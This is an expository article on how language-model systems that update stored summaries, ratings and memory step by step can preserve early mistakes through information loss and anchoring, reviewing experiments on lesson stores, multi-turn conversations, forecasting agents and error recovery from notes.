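# Anchoring and accumulated error in assessments that language models update step by step

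## What a stored assessment is and how updating differs from recomputing

A stored assessment is a summary, rating or verdict that a language model writes and a system keeps for later use. It may concern a person, a project, a legal case or a forecast, and it is based on a source record of original documents, logs or transcripts. When new data arrive, the system can update the assessment by giving the model the old assessment and the new data, or recompute it by giving the model the whole source record to judge afresh. Updating takes far less computation, and many deployed systems do it. But it can preserve an early mistake, because the model may never reread the document it got wrong. People who build or audit these systems need to know how much of the mistake remains and for how long.

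Some notation helps. Write x(t) for the data that arrive at step t, and S(t) for the assessment that the system stores after that step. An update is

S(t) = U(S(t−1), x(t))

where U stands for a call to the model with its instructions. A recomputation is

R(x(1), x(2), ..., x(t))

that is, a judgment from the whole source record, without the previous assessment. The result of a recomputation is a fresh assessment, whether the system puts it in place of the old one or only compares the two.

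*How to summarize text through iterative refinement*, a guide from LangChain, which makes tools for building on language models, gives a simple example of updating. The program summarizes the first document, then sends the model only that summary and the next document and asks for a refined summary. It repeats this until there are no documents left. When the model reaches the third document, its only information about the first is what it wrote in the summary.

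Keeping the whole history in the prompt is not enough for a recomputation. Many histories also contain the model's earlier answers, so the new assessment is not based on the source record alone.

### A supplier rated every month

Suppose a company has a language model rate the risk of each supplier every month, from 0 (no visible risk) to 100 (failure looks imminent). In month 1, the file on one supplier contains a letter about a claim of 200,000 against it. The model misreads the figure as 2,000,000 and returns a rating of 60, where a correct reading would have given 30. The system stores the 60 with a few sentences of explanation. In month 2, it sends the model that stored text and the month's new invoices and delivery logs, but not the letter, which stays in the archive. If nothing in the new material mentions the size of the claim, the model has no evidence that the 2,000,000 is wrong.

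From then on, whatever remains of the 30 surplus points is an inherited error, a mistake that came from an earlier version of the assessment. The carry-over factor is the share of an existing error that remains after one update. It determines whether this error fades within a few months or lasts for years.

If the model recomputed the assessment in month 2, it would read the letter again. It could misread the same figure a second time, especially if a bad scan caused the first error, but it would have another chance to get the figure right. The month 2 update doesn't give it that chance.

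### Why systems update anyway

The first reason is that updating requires less reading. If each month brings one batch of documents, a year of monthly recomputations means reading 1 + 2 + ... + 12 = 78 batches, compared with 12 for updates. Over five years, it means reading 1,830 batches, compared with 60. Each update also requires rereading the stored assessment, but that is usually short. AWS's *How it works*, the documentation for Amazon's AgentCore Memory service, describes the benefit of its stored summaries as letting an agent recall a long conversation without going through the entire history again.

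The context window also limits how much text a model can take in at once. *LLM-as-RNN* (Lu, Tamo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the full history of a long series of predictions grows with every step and eventually exceeds this limit. It instead has the model revise a text of bounded length after each step. The length of the input then depends only on the size of that text and of the newest observation, so the hundredth step takes about as long as the second.

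Long inputs can also make the model perform worse. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a feature that summarizes a conversation when it reaches a set length, by default 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and then drops the earlier messages from the model's input. Anthropic's reason for this, apart from the size limit, is that models "struggle to maintain focus across the full history". Recomputation is therefore a good but imperfect reference point, and it may have to be done in parts when the source record is very large.

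### Rewriting, patching and recomputing

People use "refreshing the summary" for three operations that treat an old mistake quite differently.

In a rewrite, the model receives the stored text and the new data and writes the whole text again, including sentences that the new data don't affect. The supplier's "claim of 2,000,000" may become "a large claim", which removes the wrong number that someone might have checked against the letter.

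A patch is an update that changes, adds or deletes named items and leaves the rest of the text untouched. An entry that reads "claim, 2,000,000, month 1" stays the same until an operation names it. This prevents careless rephrasing from changing correct entries, but it also means that wrong entries won't be corrected by accident. A wrong number stays in the text, where an auditor can find it.

A recomputation ignores the stored text, right or wrong, and goes back to the letter.

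Real products mix these methods. AgentCore Memory, for example, patches its store of facts by having the model choose, for each new fact, whether to add an entry, update an existing one or do nothing. For conversation summaries, the same service keeps a short global summary, which the model revises when the task changes and compresses when it grows too long, and a series of detailed summaries, each covering only the text added since the last one. The service can also store lessons drawn from an agent's past work, each with a confidence score from 0.1 to 1.0. When a new episode bears on an existing lesson, AWS instructs the model to adjust the score accordingly. The score is a stored rating that the model updates, much like the supplier's, although here the model also receives some related older episodes and so sees part of the source record again.

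Developers have not settled on one design for memory. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a memory that the assistant saves as individual topics during a chat. The older version, still available to some business customers, was a single synthesis of the user's chats, refreshed every 24 hours. OpenAI has gone roughly the other way. Its *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a legacy system that keeps an explicit list of items and an improved one that continually updates a broader summary. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* points to an advantage of short, separate files. If a user corrects an outdated company name in one file, every later conversation uses the right name. By the same logic, a wrong name in a file must carry into every later conversation.

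### When an update loses nothing

Some updates give exactly the same result as recomputing. For example, a system can track the average size of the claims against the supplier by storing their sum and count. Each new claim adds its amount to the sum and one to the count. Dividing the sum by the count gives the same mean as a pass over every claim, so the system doesn't need the old claims to update the mean. Claims of 100,000 and 300,000 give a sum of 400,000 and a count of 2. A further claim of 500,000 raises these to 900,000 and 3, so the mean is 300,000. Storing the mean without the count would not be enough, because the same new claim should move a mean over two claims much more than a mean over two hundred.

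The median is harder to update. Claims of 1, 5 and 9 (in thousands) have a median of 5, and so do claims of 4, 5 and 6. If a claim of 10 arrives, the median of the first set becomes 7, while the median of the second becomes 5.5. The stored median, the count and the new item are the same in both cases, so no rule U could return both correct answers.

Database designers have long faced this problem. In *Data Cube*, Gray, Bosworth and colleagues (1996) class the mean as "algebraic", because it can be updated from a small, fixed set of intermediate values, and the median as "holistic", because no fixed amount of storage is enough to update it. In their experience, users mostly approximate holistic functions rather than compute them exactly.

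They also noticed that taking in new items and correcting old ones are separate problems. If claims are only ever added, keeping track of the largest one just means comparing each new claim with the stored maximum. But if someone deletes or amends the largest claim, finding the new maximum requires a search through all the claims on file. Correcting the supplier's misread claim means deleting the old figure and inserting the new one. Subtracting 2,000,000 and adding 200,000 corrects a stored sum exactly, but correcting a stored maximum can require the full search. A paragraph of prose written around the wrong figure seems closer to the maximum, because no one can subtract the figure's influence from the sentences it shaped.

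Statisticians use the term sufficient statistic for a stored quantity that loses nothing. A function T of the data is sufficient for an unknown quantity θ if, given T, the distribution of the data does not depend on θ. In other words T holds everything the data can tell about θ. For a series of coin tosses, the number of heads out of a known number of tosses is sufficient for the coin's bias, and the full list of results adds nothing. For an update to match a recomputation at every step, the stored state has to meet two conditions:

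T(t) = U(T(t−1), x(t)) and R(x(1), ..., x(t)) = g(T(t))

The system must be able to compute the new state from the old state and the new item, and some function g must give the right verdict from the state alone. For the mean, the state T is the pair of sum and count, and g divides the sum by the count.

A statistic is sufficient only for a particular question. The number of heads cannot show whether the tosser switched coins halfway through, and the sum and count of a supplier's claims cannot show whether the claims are getting larger. Most questions have no short sufficient statistic. By a classical theorem, for independent draws from a distribution whose range does not depend on the unknown quantity, a sufficient statistic of bounded size exists only within the exponential families, a special class that includes the normal and Poisson distributions. Letters, invoices and delivery logs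 do not come from such distributions. Lu and colleagues say that their bounded text should act as a "semantic sufficient statistic" for the full history, but their condition requires only that predictions from the text come close to predictions from the full history, and how close they come has to be measured.

### Anchoring and information loss

Two faults can keep the supplier's rating too high. One is information loss, where the stored assessment leaves out evidence needed to check or correct it, so the model no longer has that evidence in its input. The other is anchoring, where the model has the evidence but gives it too little weight, so its new judgment stays closer to an earlier one than the evidence justifies.

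J(E) is the model's verdict on evidence E, and J(E, A) is its verdict on the same evidence when it also receives an earlier judgment A. If A is based only on E, any systematic difference between the two verdicts is anchoring. Suppose someone puts the original letter back into the month 1 prompt. Without the old rating, the model now reads the claim correctly and returns 30. With the old rating of 60 beside the letter, it returns 45, and the extra 15 points are anchoring. If it had returned 30 both times, the missing letter alone would have caused the trouble in month 2.

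An ordinary update can suffer from both information loss and anchoring. The model no longer has the old evidence, and the earlier rating can influence how it reads the new evidence. Giving the model the old evidence again fixes the information loss but may do little to reduce anchoring, and hiding the earlier rating does not restore the missing evidence.

Lost information can be recovered as long as the source record still exists, and often it does, as when the supplier's letter is in an archive. But a stored assessment can remain after its sources are gone. Anthropic explains that entries in Claude's current memory remain after the conversation that produced them expires or the user deletes it, whereas the older synthesis dropped deleted conversations. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. Once the conversation is gone, nobody can recompute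 the entry, and a mistake in it will be found only if the user notices it.

### Reasonable reliance on an earlier view

A rating that hardly moves is not by that fact anchored. Consider the running mean again. After t items,

new mean = old mean + (x(t) − old mean) / t

so the twelfth month should shift the mean by only a twelfth of the distance between the old mean and the new value. The old figure deserves its weight because it stands for eleven months of data. A model that receives a stored rating and one new month of invoices is in a similar position. It cannot see the earlier evidence, the rating is its only report of that evidence, and to set it aside would be to throw eleven months away. In month 2 of the supplier example the model may be reasoning quite sensibly from a false report.

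When the whole source record is in view, however, the earlier rating comes from evidence that the model can read for itself, so giving it separate weight counts the same evidence twice. The earlier rating can still help if each reading of the file is somewhat erratic, because averaging the two ratings can be more accurate than using either alone. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) cites research on human raters in which an earlier score aided calibration when individual ratings were noisy. The paper's own experiment found that prior scores shifted the ratings of seven out of eight language models, but it drew those scores at random, so they could not provide this benefit.

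A clearer sign of trouble is sensitivity to order, because the same evidence should lead to the same final verdict whatever order it arrives in. In probability theory, the odds on a hypothesis after some evidence are the prior odds multiplied by a factor for each item, and the order of multiplication doesn't affect the product. Say a late payment triples the odds that the supplier will fail and a new bank loan halves them. The odds end up at one and a half times their starting value, whichever the system learned of first. If the items depend on one another, the individual factors change with the order, but their product stays the same.

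When dated documents make sense on their own, the order in which the system receives them should not change its verdict. The data should still include dates, because the order of events can matter a great deal. A claim that follows a settlement, for example, means something different from one that precedes it. Some texts do need to be read in sequence, and LangChain recommends iterative refinement especially for material such as novels, where a passage depends on what came before.

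### The same faults in people

Psychologists documented the effects of starting points and order long before language models existed. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 spin. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from that number. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The number carried no information about the United Nations, so people had no good reason to let it affect their estimates.

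Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments is closer to a stored assessment because the starting point came from the participants' own unfinished work. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman attribute these results to students multiplying the first few numbers and then adjusting too little from the partial result.

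Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter showed in 1964 that a poor first look can hinder a later, better one. *Object identification in preschool children and adults* (Bernstein, Loftus and Meltzoff, 2005) describes their experiments. Adults tried to identify pictures of common objects that slowly came into focus from one of three levels of blur. The more blurred the picture was at the start, the worse they did. In a further experiment, people who watched pictures sharpen from extreme to moderate blur did far worse than people who watched them go from moderate to extreme. That comparison is a little unfair, because anyone who starts with the clearer view can name the object at once and remember it. The experiment with three starting levels does not have this problem. Bruner and Potter proposed that viewers form wrong guesses from the blurred image, which then interfere with recognition.

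Bernstein and colleagues found the same interference in adults and in children aged three to five, using drawings that were blurred, shrunk, cropped or covered with visual noise. People who began with the most degraded of 30 versions needed a clearer image to name the object than people who began halfway along. The researchers kept total viewing time equal, so those who began halfway had twice as long with each version, which may account for part of the gap. In all these picture experiments, viewers failed to use better evidence that was on the screen, so the experiments are a closer parallel to anchoring than to information loss. The model that rates the supplier in month 2 is in a worse position than those viewers because it does not have the letter.

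## Whether updating gives worse results than recomputing

An experimenter can test whether updating gives worse results by giving a model the same evidence all at once and in steps, then comparing the results. Few studies do this, and none involves a rating like the supplier's. The closest studies test agents that write lessons from past work and assistants that receive an instruction one piece at a time. In both cases, working in steps usually made the results worse. The main contrary evidence comes from a forecasting agent that discarded its history after every search and performed no worse as a result.

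### Lessons revised after every task

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that keep a store of written lessons. A language model reads the record of each attempted task and revises the store, which the agent reads before starting later tasks. The store contains advice rather than a verdict, but the update loop, S(t) = U(S(t−1), x(t)), is the same as for the monthly supplier rating.

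One comparison used ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent types commands to find, clean and move objects. A model wrote lessons from a fixed pool of expert demonstrations, either in one pass over the whole pool or batch by batch. Agents that used the batch-by-batch lessons scored 17 to 38 points lower.

The most dramatic result comes from ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 19 of these puzzles without any lessons. Zhang and colleagues then had it write lessons from the correct solutions to those same 19 puzzles and attempt them again with the lessons in its prompt. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved at least 18 of the 19. When it revised the lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6%, or 10 out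 of 19, by the tenth round. It was failing puzzles whose correct solutions it had read while writing the lessons. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share of puzzles that the model failed, while the body gives it as the share solved. Ten out of 19 fits the body better.)

A fall from 100% overstates the damage, because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved, and a model can fail a puzzle it once solved, whatever is in its prompt. When they repeated the experiment ten times, accuracy averaged 70.0% with lessons written from batched solutions and 55.8% with lessons revised puzzle by puzzle. Updating still did worse, but by about 14 points instead of more than 40.

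They also tested a larger set of 33 puzzles, each of which GPT-5.4 could solve at least half the time without lessons. Average accuracy over ten runs was 58.5% without lessons, 55.1% after one pass of updates and 38.5% after ten passes. The choice of puzzles probably favours the runs without lessons again. It can't explain the drop between one pass and ten, though, because the model had lessons both times, so more updating on the same solutions made the lessons worse.

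In other tests, the lessons helped at first, but performance later fell. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, scores rose until about step 20 and then fell through step 100. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, agents succeeded on 64% of tasks with lessons from 8 examples but on only 20% with lessons from 128, the same rate as with no lessons. Stronger models showed a similar pattern. The researchers gave four recent models full control over their own memory stores, including the ability to inspect, revise and delete entries, and tested them on 50 ARC-AGI puzzles at intervals over 400 steps.

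| Model | No lessons | Best score (step) | Score at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% (32) | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% (64) | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% (64) | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% (128) | 18% |

The best score in such a series is partly luck, so the fall from it looks bigger than it is. GPT-5.5's best score is one puzzle above its score without lessons, and Claude Sonnet 5 still solved four more puzzles at the end than it had without lessons. Even so, all four models went through hundreds of further steps and ended up below their best. The test didn't include lessons written in one pass from all 400 steps, so we don't know how well the agents would have done with them.

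Some of the stored texts show what went wrong. In one ScienceWorld run, GPT-5.4-mini revised its store 20 times. After the first round, the store included the useful exception that a lighter may be needed if the stove is broken. By the tenth round, that exception was gone, and the store included advice that the bathroom can be the right place to put a substance after measuring its temperature in the living room, a detail that presumably came from one task. The average test score had fallen from 7.45 to −7.68. By round 20 the exception was back, but the score had fallen further, to −8.66.

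One entry in WebShop was an instruction to keep turning to the next page of results until a suitable item appeared, with no definition of "suitable". Deleting that entry alone raised one agent's successes from 7 to 14 out of 50 and another's from 18 to 23, although each result comes from a single run.

### Separating the causes

Updating could make the lessons worse in three ways. The model might lose information when it first turns a solution into a lesson, earlier lessons in the prompt might lead it to write worse new ones, or it might damage good lessons by rewording them. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 400 solved puzzles one at a time and restricted what it could see and do. They kept the solutions and their order the same.

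| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy at step 400 |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and reword entries, with the store in view | 43.2% |
| Only add entries, with the store in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, with the store in view | 64.0% |
| Only add entries, with the store hidden | 70.0% |
| Write no lessons and keep the original solutions | 76.6% |

With nothing stored at all, the model solved 38.6%.

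The first compression, from solution to lesson, lowered the score from 76.6% to 70.0%. The store was hidden and rewording was forbidden, so earlier lessons couldn't influence new ones or be overwritten, and only this first step could have caused the drop. The drop may overstate the loss, because the original solutions that scored 76.6% were program code. Original solutions in ordinary language scored 70.4%, only 0.4 points more than the lessons.

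Conditioning on earlier text lowered the score more. When the model could only add entries, it scored 70.0% without seeing its earlier lessons and 50.0% when it saw them. It had the same new solution in both cases, so the 20-point difference comes from the older text. This resembles anchoring, although the model may also have left things out of a new entry because an older one seemed to cover them.

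How much rewording hurts depends on whether the model can also delete. Forbidding both rewording and deletion gained 6.8 points, while forbidding only rewording gained 20.8. Zhang and colleagues call rewriting in place the most damaging single step, which fits the gain of 20.8 but not the gain of 6.8. Perhaps deletion lets the model remove bad entries before they influence later ones. The effects of rewording and deletion interact, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the loss. A model allowed to add and delete did much better than one that could also reword, which is the useful result for choosing between rewriting and patching.

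Some of the smaller differences, such as one of 6.8 points, may be due to chance, but a difference of 20 points is hard to explain that way. The 43.2% is an average over ten runs with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The scores for the restricted versions look like single runs on 50 puzzles, since they are all even numbers.

Hiding the earlier lessons stopped helping when the model took in eight solutions per update. At step 200, it scored 58% with the store of lessons visible and 56% with it hidden. The researchers attribute this to the smaller number of updates, 50 instead of 400, since old mistakes can bias new entries at each update. Seeing the store also helps the model by showing it what the store already contains. With the store hidden, the model wrote almost five times as many entries, and the text eventually outgrew the context window.

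Long prompts do not explain the losses. Zhang and colleagues padded the prompt with unsolved puzzles until it reached about 790,000 tokens, eight times its earlier length, and GPT-5.4 lost only 3.6 points.

### Keeping the original records

In another experiment, the model could choose at each step to retain a solved puzzle in its original form, delete an entry, or consolidate several puzzles into lessons. Zhang and colleagues compared this with a version that had to consolidate every time and kept no originals, and with one that could retain and delete but never write lessons.

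The model that could choose whether to write lessons wrote few of them and filled its space for originals, whether it had room for 50 or 100. Over 400 steps, it generally solved more puzzles than the model that had to write lessons. Nearly all of the gain came from the originals. When the prompt contained only its lessons, this model did no better than with nothing stored, and the version that never wrote lessons did at least as well as the one that could choose.

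Giving the model a choice did not always help. In ten-run repeats, it scored 49.0% with a choice and 43.2% with forced lessons when solutions came one at a time, but 39.8% and 47.8% when they came in groups of eight. The evidence is stronger for having the originals in the prompt than for letting the model manage its own store.

One reason to delay writing lessons is that the model needs time to see which puzzles belong together. Its retained puzzles covered all six types in the stream only after 71 steps, or 568 examples. A model that had to write lessons from every eight examples had to group them much sooner, and it often merged different types into one lesson. A model that summarizes a supplier's file every month could have a similar problem, because it has to describe the first late delivery before it is clear whether the delay was an accident or part of a pattern.

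Original records do not always give better results than lessons written from them, because a good summary can be easier to use. Original records did better in ALFWorld, where GPT-5.4-mini averaged 91% with all the demonstrations in its prompt and 75% with the best of three lesson-writing methods. But in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with one method's lessons and at most 70% with the selections of original records tested.

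### Instructions revealed over several turns

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied a case in which the model keeps all the evidence. They cut 600 complete instructions into pieces. One was a school arithmetic problem about how long a boy will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. In one condition, the model received all the pieces as a list in a single message. In the other, a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn, and the model's own replies stayed in the conversation.

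When 15 models received all the pieces of a task together in a list, they kept on average 95.1% of the score they got from the original wording. When they received the pieces over several turns, their scores fell by an average of 39%. Lost information can't explain the drop, because every piece was still in the prompt at the end. The models even had an advantage in the longer conversations on tasks with a right-or-wrong answer, because they could try more than once and the conversation stopped at the first correct attempt.

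The models' consistency declined more than their ability. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times and compared the best runs with the worst. The score in the best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. A good result from a single trial of an updating system could therefore be luck.

In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the researchers split the same instructions into between two and eight pieces. Two pieces were enough to make the models unreliable, and splitting the instructions further made little difference.

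Another test comes close to comparing J(E, A) with J(E), the verdicts a model gives with and without seeing an earlier judgment. At the end of the conversation, the simulated user repeated every piece in one message and the model answered again. GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when it received the list with no conversation before it. GPT-4o-mini reached 66.5 after the repetition and 84.4 with the list alone. The earlier conversation made both models worse even though the final message contained all the evidence. Laban and colleagues think the models answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions and then rely on those answers.

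Newer models still have the problem, though to a lesser degree. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, down from 39%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same kinds of task. The average score fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for the older GPT-4o, and more than 20 each for DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B.

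Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' own replies caused the lower scores. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7. Working in steps had lowered scores by an average of 18.6 points across the five models, so replacing the earlier replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

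The effect varied widely around that average. Replacing the earlier replies with neutral ones raised scores by 22.3 points on tasks where the model had to call software functions, but lowered them by 13.3 points on coding tasks, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful drafts. It also made DeepSeek V3.2 worse overall. On tasks with a right-or-wrong answer, it turned about half of the failures into successes and about one in seven successes into failures. Generating an answer again would produce some changes in both directions anyway, but in 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B, neutral replies helped much more than generating the final answer again from the unchanged conversation.

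Reliance on earlier answers therefore explains part of the loss, and a large part on some tasks, but not most of the average loss. Models may also be worse at combining facts from separate messages than from one list.

These tests are harsher than a monthly assessment in one respect, because the model gets a question that it can't yet answer and often answers anyway. A supplier rating based on one month of data can be reasonable for that month, and the model may more readily treat it as provisional.

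### A forecaster that discards its history

In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) built an agent that answers yes-or-no questions about future events by searching the web. At each step, it writes a belief state with a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and open questions. It then searches again or submits a forecast, within a limit of ten steps. One version of the agent kept everything it had read and written, while the other kept only its starting instructions, the latest belief state and the latest result, much like the model that rates the supplier.

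Murphy measured accuracy with the Brier Index. If B is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, then

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √B)

A perfect forecaster scores 100. One who always answers 50% has a B of 0.25 and scores 50.

Murphy ran both versions twice on 100 questions, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the 92 questions where every run finished, the agent with the short memory scored 75.12 and the agent with the full history scored 72.72. The 95% interval for the 2.40-point difference runs from −0.17 to 4.36, which includes zero but not a large loss from discarding the history. The agent with the full history also failed to submit a forecast in 9 of its 200 runs, compared with 1 of 200 for the agent with the short memory. Murphy describes the comparison as exploratory.

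This test also doesn't quite compare updating with recomputing, because the full history contains all the earlier belief states, so both agents could see their previous verdicts. If both tended to stick to early beliefs, the test would not reveal it. The agents also chose their own searches, so they did not necessarily read the same evidence.

A different test by Murphy comes closer to a recomputation. It compared two agents on about 400 questions. Both kept their full history, but only one wrote belief states, so the other made its final forecast from the search results without a series of earlier probabilities. Writing belief states raised the score by 3.00 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.99 for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4 did not benefit, as its score changed by −0.42, with an interval from −0.86 to 0.002.

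Murphy does not know why the models differ. With belief states, repeated forecasts by the two Gemini models agreed much more closely on questions from prediction markets, while GPT-5.4's did not. Almost all of the improvement came from those market questions, where the prompt included the market's forecast. Keeping a belief state may have kept the Gemini models' forecasts close to this good outside estimate. It may also have helped the models choose better searches, but Murphy could not test that separately.

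The agent could revise an early belief. In one run, it had to predict whether a map website would display the name "Gulf of America" by a certain date. Its forecast fell from 50% to 5% after the first search, then rose to 65% when it found the executive order behind the name. The forecast stayed at 65% for several steps and ended at 28%, when the agent gave more weight to signs that the site used old, static maps. The site did not display the name by the date in question.

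### What could reconcile the results

The number of updates is an obvious difference. Murphy's agent took at most ten steps, while some of the lesson stores went through 400 updates. In ScienceWorld and in the tests of the four recent models, performance peaked at step 20 or later, so a test that stopped at step ten would have missed the decline. Larger batches also helped GPT-5.4. After the same 400 puzzle solutions, its accuracy was 43.2% with one solution per update, 47.8% with eight and 59.0% with 32. But a larger batch also lets the model compare more solutions at once, which could help by itself. And the models that Laban and colleagues tested had trouble after only two turns, so a short series isn't always safe.

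The contents of the stored text may matter too. Murphy's belief state includes evidence on both sides, which the model can reweigh when new facts arrive. Many of the lessons were general rules without the cases behind them. The good results from original puzzle solutions are consistent with this explanation, but none of these studies compares a bare verdict with a verdict plus evidence over the same series of updates. Murphy's test of the belief state can't settle the question either, because both agents kept their full history.

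Murphy's agent could also recover lost evidence by repeating a search or reopening a web page, and it had the original question available at every step. The model that updates the supplier's rating cannot retrieve the letter. Removing the agent's ability to revisit pages would show whether this difference matters, but Murphy left that ability in both versions.

The kind of task may also matter. A forecaster follows one question, whereas a store of lessons has to serve many problems, and a rule from one can mislead the agent on another. In *AgentStream*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) mixed tasks from six benchmarks into one stream and found that results depended on how experience was stored. GPT-5.4 averaged 45.8% with nothing stored, 50.4% with a method that retrieves relevant memories and 42.4% with one that builds its lessons into the prompt. Zhang and colleagues put every stored entry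 in the prompt, so some of their losses may come from irrelevant lessons. A supplier's file is more like the forecaster's single question. But no one in these studies planted a specific false fact, like the claim of 2,000,000, and followed it through later updates, so they give no carry-over factor for such a mistake.

Training can also make a large difference. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, solve school maths problems that arrived in pieces. After each piece, the model rewrote a memory of at most 256 tokens and lost access to the piece. It solved 37.0% of the problems before training and 87.7% after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. Models trained this way also did better than models trained on full histories, even when both had the full history during the test. But they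 still had trouble with irrelevant text. On harder maths problems, the trained Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 43.8% when the researchers inserted four irrelevant passages between turns.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, instead trained small models to wait until they had enough information and then answer as they would have if everything had arrived at once. On maths problems given in pieces, the models reached 92 to 100% of their original single-message performance. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models already had the ability but failed to use it in conversation. If so, some of the loss from updating comes from a habit that training can remove, at least over a few turns. Nobody has shown that such training would protect a store through hundreds of updates. Both groups also trained their models on maths problems, which have a single correct answer,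 unlike a supplier's risk rating.

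## Choosing what to store

A stored assessment usually has a length limit, so the model that writes it must leave out most of the source record. For the supplier, it could store the conclusion (a risk rating of 60), the evidence (a claim of 2,000,000, from a letter in month 1) or both. The choice matters most when someone later questions the rating, because a model that has only the 60 can repeat it or guess, but can't work it out again. The experiments so far support storing the evidence first, with links to the original documents, and the conclusion in a separate field.

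### A planted error and a later correction

*Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tests whether a model can correct an old mistake when all it has is a short note from an earlier session. One problem is a shopping list of 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each, for which the correct total is $46.

The first step is to plant an error. The opening message lists the items but adds that, according to a note, the pens come to $27. A model that accepts this figure gets a total of $55. For up to eight more turns, the conversation reuses the wrong figure, and no one recalculates it.

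A program then compresses the session into a note with a fixed character limit. One version of the note has only the conclusion, "You concluded the total before tax was $55." Another has the line items but no total. A third has the wrong total plus enough neutral filler to make it at least as long as the version with the line items.

Next, a new session begins, in which the model sees only the note and a correction. The correction names the error, the pens subtotal, without giving the right figure. The last step is to check whether the model answers exactly $46, so no human or model has to judge the answer. The recovery rate is the share of trials in which it does:

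recovery rate = Pr[M(m, δ) = y*]

Here M is the model, m is the note, δ is the correction, and y* is the right answer. Kwon ran 32 such arithmetic problems, most of them three times.

| What the note contains | Llama 3.1 8B | Grok 4.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong total only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wrong total and filler | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| Line items only | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
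| Line items and wrong total | 0.95 | – | 1.00 |

The zeros in the first row were inevitable. Many shopping lists add up to $55, and the note doesn't identify the right one, so even a strong model fails completely. Kwon accepts that this part follows from the definition. The second row is still useful because it shows that the line items help through their content, not by making the note longer.

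When a note contained only the conclusion, even giving the model the right total didn't always lead to a correct answer. Llama and Sonnet adopted the new figure every time, but Opus did so on only 22% of problems and otherwise declined to answer. When the note included the line items, Sonnet and Opus also resisted false corrections. Both recalculated and answered $46 in every trial when the user insisted that the total was definitely $55. Llama was easier to mislead, and accepted the wrong total in every trial where the user repeated it over four turns.

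Storing both the line items and the wrong total lowered Llama's recovery rate by about five points and did not lower the Claude models' rates. The drop may be larger if the note also contains the faulty step. Llama's recovery rate was 0.61 when its note held the line items, the false pens subtotal and the wrong total, but 0.85 when the note held the same contents with filler, so it is hard to say how much harm the false subtotal does.

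Kwon also used logic puzzles, such as working out a seating order from clues. Recovery rates were 0.79 for Llama and 0.96 for Grok when the notes included the clues, compared with 0.05 and 0.50 when the notes were written around the conclusion. Grok did fairly well with the notes written around the conclusion because they still contained a corrupted clue that narrowed down the answer.

### When the whole conversation is still available

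In a separate experiment, Kwon left the entire conversation in Llama's prompt. The line items were still there, so missing information could not explain any failure to correct the total.

After one turn built on the wrong figure, a correction that named the pens subtotal worked in 79% of trials, and a vague one ("something above is wrong, recheck") worked in 42%. After eight turns, the rates were 50% and 4%. The vague correction's success rate didn't fall steadily, since it was 58% after four turns. Each of these percentages is based on only 24 trials. Putting unrelated text between the error and the vague correction raised the correction's success rate from 17% to 50%.

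The same model got the right total 99% of the time from a short note listing the line items. It could do the arithmetic, so the long conversation must have caused the errors, which fits anchoring. A short list of evidence can therefore be better than a full transcript that repeats the wrong conclusion. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that original puzzle solutions worked better than lessons written from them, because those original solutions were correct.

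### Memory tools and an automatic prompt

Kwon wrote those notes from templates, knowing which facts determined the answer, but real memory tools have to find those facts themselves. Kwon gave the same conversations to three such tools: LangChain's running summary, mem0, which extracts facts into a searchable store, and a simple search that retrieves the four most similar turns. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the stored text for the first two.

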